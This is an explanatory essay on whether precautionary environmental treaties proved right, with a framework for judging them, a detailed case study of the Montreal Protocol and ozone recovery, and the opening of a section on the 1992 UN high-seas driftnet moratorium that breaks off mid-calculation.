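# Were Precautionary Treaties Right? What Later Science Found About Treaties Adopted Under Uncertainty

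## How later science can judge a treaty

A precautionary treaty is an international agreement, or a binding or widely observed decision under one, that restricts an activity before scientists agree that it causes serious harm. Governments have made several since the early 1980s. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. In 1985 twenty-one countries agreed to cut the sulphur emissions that contribute to acid rain. In 1987 twenty-four signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Later decisions halted fishing with very large driftnets on the high seas, the dumping of radioactive waste in the ocean and, for some years, the approval of new genetically modified crops in Europe.

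Research on all these subjects continued after governments acted, often for decades, so what governments feared can now be compared with what scientists found. The comparison is difficult because governments can be right about a danger but wrong about the remedy, and because a treaty that works prevents the harm that would have proved them right.

### The precautionary principle

The idea behind these agreements is that a government may act against a suspected danger without waiting for proof. Lawyers call this the precautionary principle. Dimitrov (2010) reports in *O princípio da precaução nas políticas ambientais globais* that legal historians trace it to a West German air pollution law of 1976 and to Germany's part in later negotiations over the North Sea. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there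 are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, calls Principle 15 the most authoritative version of the precautionary principle and finds four elements in it. The trigger is a threat of serious or irreversible harm. The timing rule allows action before the uncertainty is resolved. The response must be cost-effective, which leaves room for much milder steps than a ban. The last element, iteration, is only implied. Knowledge improves but never becomes fully certain, so early measures are provisional and should be revisited. Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof, so two governments can both follow it and still disagree over whether the regulator must show harm or the producer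 must show safety.

The Rio Declaration allows regulators to act under uncertainty. The World Charter for Nature of 1982, which Dimitrov quotes, goes further and holds that an activity should not proceed where its possible adverse effects are not fully understood. Applegate argues that negotiators have steadily weakened this stronger form of precaution. He also cites a count of fifty-three binding and forty-five non-binding international instruments that refer to precaution in some form. Sources disagree about how far precaution binds states that have not signed such an instrument. Two scholars whom Applegate cites regard it as customary international law, while a later review, *Precautionary Principle in Adjudicating Uncertainties*, finds that it lacks that force.

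The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories, separates three of the conditions that people call "uncertainty" in ordinary speech. Under risk, people know what can go wrong and how likely it is, as has been true of asbestos dust since about 1965. Under uncertainty, they know what could go wrong but not how likely it is. The agency's example is antibiotics in animal feed, which scientists suspected from 1969 of breeding resistant bacteria in humans. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of the harm. Before 1974, for example, no one had connected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, with the ozone layer.

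Precautionary treaties address harms that are suspected but not yet well measured. Nobody can negotiate a treaty against a harm that nobody has imagined, and a treaty against a well-measured risk is preventive rather than precautionary. CFCs became a suspected threat in 1974, when two scientific papers proposed a mechanism by which such chemicals could destroy ozone. Other harms can remain unknown at that stage, and researchers investigating the suspected harm sometimes discover one of them. A restriction can then prove justified for reasons its negotiators did not have.

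### Right and wrong restrictions

Setting what governments did against what the activity turned out to be gives four combinations.

| | The activity proves seriously harmful | The activity proves harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restricted it | Correct restriction | False positive |
| Governments did not restrict it | False negative | Correct inaction |

A false negative is a failure to restrict an activity that later proved seriously harmful, such as the use of leaded petrol. Senior public health scientists in the United States warned against it in 1925, but the industry kept a near-monopoly on research into its effects until the 1970s, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*. A false positive is a restriction on an activity that later evidence shows, with high confidence, did not pose the suspected risk. Hansen and Tickner also apply this standard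 to domestic regulation in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. A restriction is not a false positive just because no damage has been found, if nobody has looked for damage or the studies were too short to detect it.

The table is too coarse to judge a real treaty. Harm comes in sizes, and a restriction can cover the dangerous use of a substance along with ten safe ones. Four questions bring out the differences:

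1. Was the hazard real?
2. Was it large?
3. Did the restriction fit it?
4. What did the restriction cost?

Size is a separate question because a real effect may be trivial. A pollutant that measurably changes the chemistry of a few lakes does not call for the same response as one that kills the fish in thousands of lakes. Fit is how well the remedy matches the danger. A ban on all uses fits badly if only one use did the damage, and so does a weak limit on something that should have been stopped altogether. Cost includes more than what industry pays. The European Environment Agency counts lost innovation among the costs of excessive precaution, but in its later volume it warns that estimates tend to capture the costs of acting and miss the benefits, because compliance costs fall early and on identifiable firms while the benefits are spread thinly over many people and many years.

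The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | What later evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Vindicated | The hazard was real and large, and the restriction fitted it |
| Vindicated for partly different reasons | The restriction was justified, but some of the harm differs from what governments feared at adoption |
| Overbroad | The hazard was real, but the restriction also covers uses that were harmless or manageable |
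| False positive | With high confidence, the activity did not pose the suspected risk |
| No verdict | The evidence is too thin or too disputed to decide |

The table leaves out cost because cost determines how much a mistake mattered, not whether a treaty was a mistake. A treaty against an imaginary danger is a false positive even if it was cheap, and an expensive treaty may be well worth having if the danger is grave.

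### A sensible bet can lose

All five verdicts concern the hazard and the remedy. They do not cover whether governments decided well, because governments had to decide on what they knew at the time.

Suppose a group of states can phase out an industrial solvent for $2 billion. Their scientists estimate a 20% chance that the solvent is poisoning fisheries, which would cause $30 billion in losses. The expected loss from leaving it in use is $6 billion, three times the cost of the phase-out. If the phase-out would prevent the whole loss, it is worth its cost at any probability above 2/30, or about 7%. The states go ahead, and ten years later researchers establish that the solvent was harmless, as the scientists had thought 80% likely. The hazard turned out to be a false positive, but the decision was still a good one. States that made ten independent decisions of this kind would expect eight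 of the phase-outs to prove unnecessary. They would spend $20 billion in all and avert about $60 billion in losses.

A poor decision to adopt a treaty can also turn out well by luck. If the scientists had put the chance of harm at 1%, the expected loss would have been $0.3 billion, so a phase-out costing $2 billion would have been a poor decision even if the solvent later proved deadly.

States can also wait for better evidence, which opponents of a treaty often prefer. Suppose that a five-year study costing $0.1 billion would settle the question, and that no damage could occur in the meantime. The states would pay for the study and, with a probability of 20%, for the phase-out as well, an expected total of $0.5 billion. That is much less than the $2 billion cost of acting at once. But if half the fisheries' losses, $15 billion, would occur during those five years and could not be undone,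 the expected cost of waiting rises to $3.5 billion, and acting at once is better. The case for acting before the evidence is in therefore depends heavily on how much damage the delay would make "irreversible", in Rio's word.

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made a related point in a 1965 lecture quoted by the European Environment Agency. He thought slight evidence was enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion proved wrong, but that very strong evidence was needed to make people give up cigarettes or change the fuel they burned at home. Laws also differ in how much evidence they require. On the agency's scale, the invented 20% counts as "weak" evidence, as does the "scientific suspicion of risk" that was enough for action under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, while criminal courts require more than 90%.

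Real negotiators face uncertainty rather than risk because they have no agreed probability, such as 20%, to work with. A later judge can therefore seldom say with confidence that a particular decision was wise or foolish. Looking at many cases together helps somewhat. If the suspected hazard proved real in a large share of comparable cases (the base rate), acting early was probably a good general policy, regardless of how any single treaty turned out. How good a policy it was depends on which cases one accepts as comparable and on the sums at stake in each.

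### The missing comparison

Judging a treaty by its results requires knowing what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to model it. In the case of acid rain, a United States government programme reported in 1996, as Hansen and Tickner recount, that acid deposition had damaged certain sensitive forests at high elevations, that most forests showed no known damage, and that the damage might spread if deposition did not fall. If emissions then fell and the remaining forests stayed healthy, a survey of the trees could not show whether the danger had been small or the cuts had come in time. Only a model of forests under continued pollution could do that, and its reliability would depend on its assumptions about soils, trees and future emissions.

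Assumptions about people's behavior matter as much. The European Environment Agency notes that Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, ten years before the Montreal Protocol. A model in which every firm keeps using CFCs until a treaty bans them will overstate the treaty's effect. But firms may make such voluntary changes partly because they expect regulation, and that influence is hard to measure precisely.

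A ban can also end the activity whose effects scientists would need to observe. The European Environment Agency lists "lost lines of scientific inquiry" among the drawbacks of too much precaution.

### Which uncertainty stops a treaty

Governments chose which scientific warnings to act on, so the treaties we can judge are not a random sample of those warnings. Dimitrov's *Precaution in global environmental politics* offers an account of how governments chose. He argues that "scientific uncertainty" lumps together three kinds of knowledge: the extent of a problem, its causes, and its consequences across borders. He therefore objects when scholars cite the ozone agreements, as they often do, as proof that states will act under scientific uncertainty. For four problems, he rates what international scientific assessments contained on each kind of knowledge when governments were making their decisions.

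| Problem | Consequences across borders | Extent | Causes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | High | Low | Medium | Treaty |
| Acid rain | Medium to high | High | Medium | Treaty |
| Deforestation | Low | High | High | No treaty |
| Coral reef decline | Low | Medium | Medium | No treaty |

The treaties differ from the failures only in the column on consequences. Negotiators in Montreal lacked reliable measurements of ozone loss, but nobody disputed what more ultraviolet light would do to skin, eyes, crops and plankton. For forests, governments had good figures on the rate of loss and a fair understanding of its causes, but they could not tell from assessments how much felling one country's trees harmed another country. Eight rounds of talks between 1995 and 2000 ended without agreement on a convention. No state asked for negotiations on coral reefs.

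Dimitrov proposes that governments act out of self-interest. A government accepts limits on its own industry in return for limits on everyone else's, and it cannot judge what that exchange is worth unless it knows that other countries' conduct causes harm at home. It still has a reason to bargain when it is unsure how large the harm is, but not when it is unsure whether the harm crosses the border at all.

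The argument is plausible, but it rests on only four cases, and the ratings are his own. One rating is questionable because he dates the first conclusive evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole to after the signing of the Protocol, whereas the European Environment Agency dates the hole's discovery to 1985, two years before the signing. Forests also differ from the ozone layer in ways unrelated to the state of the science. They stand on national territory, and developing countries opposed a forest convention, arguing that forests were a national matter. Brazil's environment minister said in 1992 that his country saw no need for a convention until the uncertainties about greenhouse gas emissions were cleared up. That may have been his reason, or it may have been a convenient justification for a refusal he would have given anyway.

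If Dimitrov is even roughly right, governments mostly adopt treaties when the kind of harm is already well understood and only its amount or exact cause is uncertain. Such treaties would probably prove right more often than scientific warnings in general, so a good record among them would be weak evidence about dangers whose consequences are in dispute.

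## Ozone-depleting chemicals: the 1987 Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of a precautionary treaty that proved right. Later science supports that reputation, although the theory its negotiators relied on was wrong about where and how fast ozone would disappear.

Ozone is a form of oxygen whose molecules have three atoms instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 11 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which damages skin, eyes and crops. Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which deplete ozone, because they do not burn, have low toxicity and rarely react with other substances.

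### What scientists knew, and when

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, published *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, which traced what happens to CFCs after release. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

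Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland had laboratory chemistry and a calculation, but no measurements of ozone loss. Even so, by December they were calling for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, according to Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, a history from an institute that campaigns for fast action on climate. The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries banned most such uses within a few years.

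The US National Academy of Sciences then estimated, four times in eight years, how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions stayed constant. The table lists these estimates alongside the lowest ozone amounts satellites recorded over Antarctica, from NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. A typical amount, 300 units, would form a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at ground level.

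| Year of estimate | Academy's estimate of eventual global loss | Lowest ozone over Antarctica (Dobson units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% | no satellite series yet |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 194 |
| 1982 | 5–9% | 173 |
| 1984 | 2–4% | 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 |

The two columns measure different things. One is a worldwide average many decades ahead, and the other is the loss at the worst spot on the worst day of one year. The Academy's figure changed mainly because laboratories remeasured the reaction speeds. Anyone who followed it in 1984 would have concluded that the danger was shrinking, when the loss over Antarctica was already severe but nobody had yet reported it.

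In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Halley station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Satellite data then showed that the thinning, which no model had predicted, covered the whole continent.

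Scientists disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Some suspected chlorine. Others thought that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. From August to November 1986, an expedition of 18 scientists took measurements from McMurdo, the American base in Antarctica. They found too little of these nitrogen compounds to support the solar theory. In a statement that Morris reprints, they said only that chlorine "probably plays an important role".

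Governments signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by 1998. They also had to freeze their consumption of three halons, bromine compounds used in some fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates did not discuss the Antarctic ozone hole and based their bargaining on the global models.

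The decisive measurements came in August and September 1987, when a NASA research aircraft flew repeatedly from southern Chile into the polar stratosphere to measure ozone and chlorine monoxide (ClO), which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. James Anderson, William Brune and Michael Proffitt later compared the two in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (1989). On 23 August, chlorine monoxide was already very high over Antarctica, but ozone was nearly normal. By 16 September, the day of the signing, ozone had fallen sharply wherever chlorine monoxide was high. Small rises in one also matched small falls in the other along the flight path, a pattern that neither winds nor sunspots could produce.

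In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists convened by NASA, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live, had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986. DuPont, the largest producer, announced later that month that it would stop making CFCs.

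This sequence largely settles the disagreement over dates between Dimitrov and the European Environment Agency. Scientists had established in 1985 that the ozone hole existed, but the treaty was still precautionary, though narrowly, because they did not establish the hole's cause until about six months after the signing.

### The chemistry the models lacked

Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). The early models contained reactions between gases, and these two compounds hardly react with each other as gases. Over Antarctica, however, they react readily on the surface of cloud particles.

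1. In the dark polar winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, cuts off the air over Antarctica. The air cools below about −78 °C, and thin clouds of nitric acid and ice form.
2. On the cloud particles the two compounds react quickly: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air.
3. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, and the larger ones sink. The air loses the nitrogen that would otherwise have bound the chlorine again.
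4. When the sun returns in late winter, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide.
5. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at this height in weak sunlight. Chlorine monoxide reacts with itself instead: ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂. Sunlight splits the product and frees both chlorine atoms. Each round turns two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen.

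The last step requires two molecules of chlorine monoxide to meet, so its speed rises with the square of their concentration, and doubling the concentration makes this cycle run four times as fast. This helps explain how a gradual rise in chlorine could open a hole within a few years. Susan Solomon and three colleagues, including Rowland, proposed the cloud reactions in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986), and Luisa and Mario Molina worked out the reaction of chlorine monoxide with itself in 1987.

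The early models had predicted that the main damage would occur about 40 kilometres up, where ozone is sparse, and would be spread over the globe and over many decades. The predicted loss at that height did occur, but the largest losses were over Antarctica, between about 12 and 20 kilometres up, where most of the ozone was now disappearing within about six weeks each spring.

The negotiators were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but they didn't know about the role of polar clouds, which made the danger worse than they thought. Without those clouds, CFCs would still have thinned the ozone layer, but by amounts closer to the Academy's low estimates, and the treaty would look much less impressive today. The Academy's central estimate had fallen about fivefold in five years, so the negotiators could have known in 1987 that the models were unreliable, but nobody could have known whether they overstated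 or understated the danger.

### A world without the treaty

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues made the best-known estimate of what the treaty prevented, in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). They used a model in which chemistry, winds and temperature affect one another, and compared a run where ozone-depleting substances follow the regulated path with one where they grow by 3% a year without limit.

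In the simulation without regulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar holes last all year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere, stable until the 2050s, then falls almost to zero within about five years because the air there has become cold enough for the cloud reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern summer at middle latitudes.

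In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), Paul Young and colleagues linked models of ozone, climate, ultraviolet damage to plants and the carbon cycle to estimate what would happen without the treaty. They estimated that plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon at the end of this century, and that the carbon dioxide left in the air would add 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and their direct effect would add about 1.7 °C more. The range for carbon is wide because the team had to assume how strongly ultraviolet light slows plant growth, and the doses in the later decades are far higher than plants normally receive.

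The figures for 2065 and 2100 are the least realistic, since governments would be very unlikely to let CFCs increase for eighty years as sunburn got worse. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues studied an earlier period, for which this objection is weaker, in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015). They estimated that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic in the cold winter of 2011.

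Even this compares the treaty with no treaty, whereas judging *early* action requires comparing it with late action. If governments had waited for the Ozone Trends Panel, they would have lost six months, plus the time needed to negotiate a new treaty. A delay of two or three years would have added a good deal of chlorine, because CFCs stay in the air for decades to centuries, but it would not have led to the outcome in Newman's second run. Most of the benefit in these models comes from having controls at all. Precaution added a few years and a working treaty that governments could tighten as soon as the cause was clear. The spray-can bans of the 1970s were a bolder use of precaution, because those governments acted on a calculation about ten years before anyone reported a hole.

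### Detecting the recovery

Chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, but it is difficult to show that ozone has responded because the weather changes the hole so much from year to year. In *Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer* (2016), Susan Solomon and colleagues therefore studied the hole in September, when chlorine chemistry matters more and weather less than in October, the month scientists had usually studied. Balloon and satellite measurements showed that the September hole had shrunk by about 4.5 million square kilometres between 2000 and 2015, give or take 4.1 million. In model runs, falling chlorine accounted for more than half of the shrinkage. This first detection was fragile because the margin of error was nearly as large as the result.

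Peidong Wang and colleagues used a more demanding test in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025). Falling chlorine should restore ozone at particular heights in particular months. This pattern, called a fingerprint, differs from those that greenhouse gases or random weather would produce. The team derived the patterns from many model runs and searched for them in satellite data beginning in 2005. By 2018 the chlorine pattern stood out from natural variation with 95% confidence.

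In *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* (2023), Hannah Kessenich and colleagues accept the signs of recovery in early spring but find that October ozone in the middle stratosphere, at the core of the hole, fell by 26% between 2004 and 2022. They attribute the loss to changes in the descent of air from above. If they are right, chlorine is falling as planned and another process is offsetting part of the benefit. That would make recovery harder to forecast, but CFCs would still be a cause of ozone depletion.

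The ozone hole was relatively small in 2025 and large in 2026. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), citing NASA and NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, reports that the 2025 hole averaged 18.71 million square kilometres over the peak weeks from 7 September to 13 October. It began to break up nearly three weeks earlier than had been usual in the past decade. In 2026 the average over the same weeks was 25 million square kilometres, with a peak of 27.1 million on 18 September, according to Rediff (2026). NASA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, though it was not as deep as other large holes.

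An unusually strong polar vortex caused the large ozone hole in 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, large atmospheric waves normally rise from below and disturb the vortex. In 2026 these waves were weak, so the cold air persisted over a larger area. That air still contained plenty of chlorine. The excess chlorine, measured against levels before the ozone hole first appeared, has fallen by only about a third since 2000, and what remains can produce a very large hole in a cold spring.

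Newman estimates that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports. The average hole grew by more than 6 million square kilometres between 2025 and 2026, so one year's weather can affect its size more than the decline in chlorine has so far. The hole's size in any single year is therefore poor evidence for or against recovery. A more persistent change is that the hole has been forming later in the season, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) called "a robust indication of initial recovery", as quoted in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025).

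WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme assess the science every four years. According to the 2022 assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Scientists completed the executive summary of the next assessment in 2026, and the full report is due at the end of that year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

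Those dates may slip because the treaty exempts feedstocks, the ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that about 0.5% would leak, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The real figure is about 3.6%, and feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The team estimates that the leaks will delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven, as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

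### What the phase-out cost

Before 1987, CFC producers and users warned of severe disruption. American industry pointed to about $135 billion worth of equipment that depended on CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency was more optimistic but still overestimated the cost at first. In 1988 it estimated that halving CFC use would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it expected to eliminate CFCs entirely by 1996 for $2.20 per kilogram.

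Hart Hodges collected similar cases for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, in *Falling Prices* (1997). Carmakers said in 1993 that the switch from CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but the later estimate was $40 to $400. Industries fighting a regulation have reason to exaggerate its cost, so such comparisons need care. James Hammitt made a more careful comparison using market prices in *Are the Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (2000), and found that forecasts had been too high for the two most common CFCs but not for CFC-113, a solvent. Costs were generally below forecast because firms found substitutes faster than expected. Many electronics manufacturers, for example, switched from CFCs to water for cleaning circuit boards or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

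Some users paid more than the benefit to the ozone layer could easily justify. Asthma inhalers used a tiny share of the world's CFCs, and the treaty allowed exemptions for them for years. When the United States ended its exemption at the end of 2008, patented inhalers replaced cheap generic ones. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that the average amount privately insured patients paid per prescription for a common asthma drug rose from $13.60 to $25.00, and that use of the drug fell slightly.

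Estimates of the Protocol's net benefit are positive but vary enormously. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency expected the Protocol to cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from the value it placed on cancer deaths averted over more than a century. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the worldwide cost from 1987 to 2060 at $235 billion. It estimated the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, and also projected about 333,500 fewer deaths from skin cancer, which it did not value in money. The Canadian figures are more useful for judging the treaty because the benefits exceed the costs even without counting health.

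Richer countries also pay for part of the transition in poorer ones. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million in funding for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Substitutes that warm the climate

Manufacturers first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, which became the usual refrigerant in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

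This reduced but did not eliminate the treaty's climate benefit. A tonne of CFC-12 has roughly seven times the warming effect of a tonne of HFC-134a, which replaced it. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (2007) that by 2010 the Protocol would have cut greenhouse emissions by five to six times as much as the first round of targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

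In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the parties agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% by the late 2040s. This should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 assessment, as cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Most countries have joined the amendment, but compliance is hard to verify for at least HFC-23. Measurements of this very potent greenhouse gas, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, do not match the emissions that countries report. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

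### The four questions

The hazard was real. Aircraft measurements in 1987 linked chlorine directly to ozone destruction, and laboratory chemistry, satellite records and the timing of the recovery are all consistent with that link.

The harm from ozone depletion was large, and larger than most estimates available when the treaty was signed. The ozone hole was more severe than anything in the models of the time. Scenarios without regulation end in severe damage to health and crops, even after allowing generously for the action governments would eventually have taken.

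The 1987 text was too weak, because halving CFC use would have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the atmosphere without reversing it. Governments corrected this in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, when they replaced the cuts with a complete phase-out and added more chemicals. The amended treaty fits the threat well, with two exceptions. Its exemption for chemicals used as feedstocks is too loose, and the final ban on a few small uses, such as inhalers, did little for the ozone layer.

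The restriction's total cost is probably a few hundred billion dollars worldwide over seven decades, less than early forecasts implied and well below the estimated benefits. The warming from HFCs is another drawback, although CFCs would have caused much more warming.

The Montreal Protocol was *vindicated*. The harm governments feared, more ultraviolet light reaching the ground, was enough to justify the treaty. The climate benefit was largely a bonus, because governments negotiated over ozone even though Veerabhadran Ramanathan had described the greenhouse effect of CFCs in 1975.

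## Large driftnets on the high seas: the UN moratorium of 1992

A driftnet hangs vertically in the sea between a row of floats and a row of weights, and entangles whatever swims into it. Coastal fishers have used small ones for centuries. Around 1980, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan began setting far longer ones in the North Pacific to catch flying squid. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, later counted 783 squid vessels in the three fleets, with about 34,500 kilometres of net in total. Other boats used driftnets with a larger mesh to catch tuna and billfish.

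On 22 December 1989 the UN General Assembly, in Resolution 44/225, recommended moratoria on all large-scale driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992. A region could avoid the moratorium, or lift it later, if the states concerned adopted conservation measures "based upon statistically sound analysis". In the South Pacific, where island states feared for their albacore tuna, the fishing was to end a year earlier. The United States and its co-sponsors had proposed a text that called driftnetting "an indiscriminate fishing method", but the Assembly agreed only that it "can be" one.

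In October 1991 Japan proposed keeping the 1989 terms and studying the matter further. Two months later the UN General Assembly (1991) instead adopted Resolution 46/215, which called for states to halve their driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and stop it on all the high seas by 31 December. The resolution had no exception for regions with good data and, like the whaling moratorium, no end date. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but most states complied with this one, according to Salem Press' *Great Events from History*. The United States was also preparing trade sanctions against countries that did not comply.

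Everyone agreed that the nets killed many animals besides squid, but governments disagreed about whether those deaths threatened whole populations. The Assembly did not claim to have proof that they did, but noted that the states reviewing the data had "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact". This wording put the burden of proof on the fishing nations.

### Counting the catch

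Before 1989 almost nobody outside the fleets had recorded what the nets caught. In 1989 a pilot programme put observers on some Japanese squid vessels, and in 1990 Japan, Canada and the United States placed 74 observers on the Japanese squid fleet. Observers also worked on Korean and Taiwanese boats and, from late 1990, on Japan's large-mesh fleet.

In *A Day in the Life of a Squid Driftnet Observer* (1990), Greg Morgan describes standing above the deck of a Korean vessel from one in the morning until noon, with a counter in each hand, as the crew hauled in 70 kilometres of net. He used a table of random numbers to choose which sections to watch. Observers missed animals that fell out of the net under water, and some that dropped out in the dark, so their counts were probably too low.

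Scientists estimated a fleet's total catch by dividing the observed catch by the length of net watched, then multiplying by the length of all the net the fleet had set. In 1990 observers watched 2.28 million of the Japanese squid fleet's 22.8 million standard 50-metre panels, so the multiplier for the observed catch is ten. Most of the observed counts below come from a US government study cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Argue Against Ban on Drift Nets*. The turtle count comes from *Bycatch of Marine Turtles in North Pacific High-Seas Driftnet Fisheries*, by Wetherall, Balazs and colleagues.

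| Japanese squid fleet, 1990 | Observed | Multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Whales and dolphins | 1,758 | about 17,600 |
| Seabirds | 30,464 | about 305,000 |
| Blue sharks | 81,956 | about 820,000 |
| Turtles (most released alive) | 35 | about 350 |

Simple multiplication assumes that the observed boats fished in the same places and months as the rest. Wetherall and colleagues checked this for turtles by estimating each area and season separately. They got a total of 375, with a 95% confidence range of 255 to 499, compared with 347 from simple multiplication. The choice of method therefore added less uncertainty than the small number of turtles seen.

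The figures for the other squid fleets are much weaker. Observers watched only 2.7% of the Korean fishing and saw six turtles. Taiwan's official statistics did not separate squid boats from large-mesh boats, so the team had to assume that a third of the fishing was for squid. American officials warned in the National Marine Fisheries Service's *1990 Observations of the Taiwanese High Seas Driftnet Fisheries* (1991), a joint report with Taiwanese scientists, that anyone scaling up the Taiwanese counts should do so "with great caution". Observers had boarded boats where they could, with no formal plan for sampling the fishing grounds, and the two countries had trained their observers differently.

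### From deaths to a population

Seventeen thousand dead dolphins might be a trivial loss or a disastrous one. It depends on how many are alive and how fast they can replace their losses, and dolphins breed slowly. American regulators assume that a dolphin population can grow by at most about 4% a year. Since 1994 they have calculated the number of deaths caused by people that a population can bear as follows:

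tolerable deaths per year = minimum abundance × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

The recovery factor ranges from 0.1 to 1, and regulators set it lower for populations that are depleted or poorly known. With a factor of 0.5, a population of at least 100,000 dolphins could sustain 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1,000 deaths a year.

The northern right whale dolphin, a slender species without a dorsal fin, was the most worrying case in the squid fishery. In *Effects of High-Seas Driftnet Fisheries on the Northern Right Whale Dolphin*, Mangel (1993) used simple "worst-case" estimates of depletion to put the population at 24 to 73% of its 1978 level. The range is wide because scientists did not know how many dolphins were left.

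A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the estimate of the living population. If births only balanced natural deaths, the nets caused the whole decline, and the share of dolphins remaining is N/(N + K), where N is the number still alive and K is the number the nets have killed since 1978. The nets then killed about 0.4 dolphins for every one now alive if 73% remain, and about 3.2 if 24% remain. The same death toll can produce both results only if one estimate of the living population is more than eight times the other.

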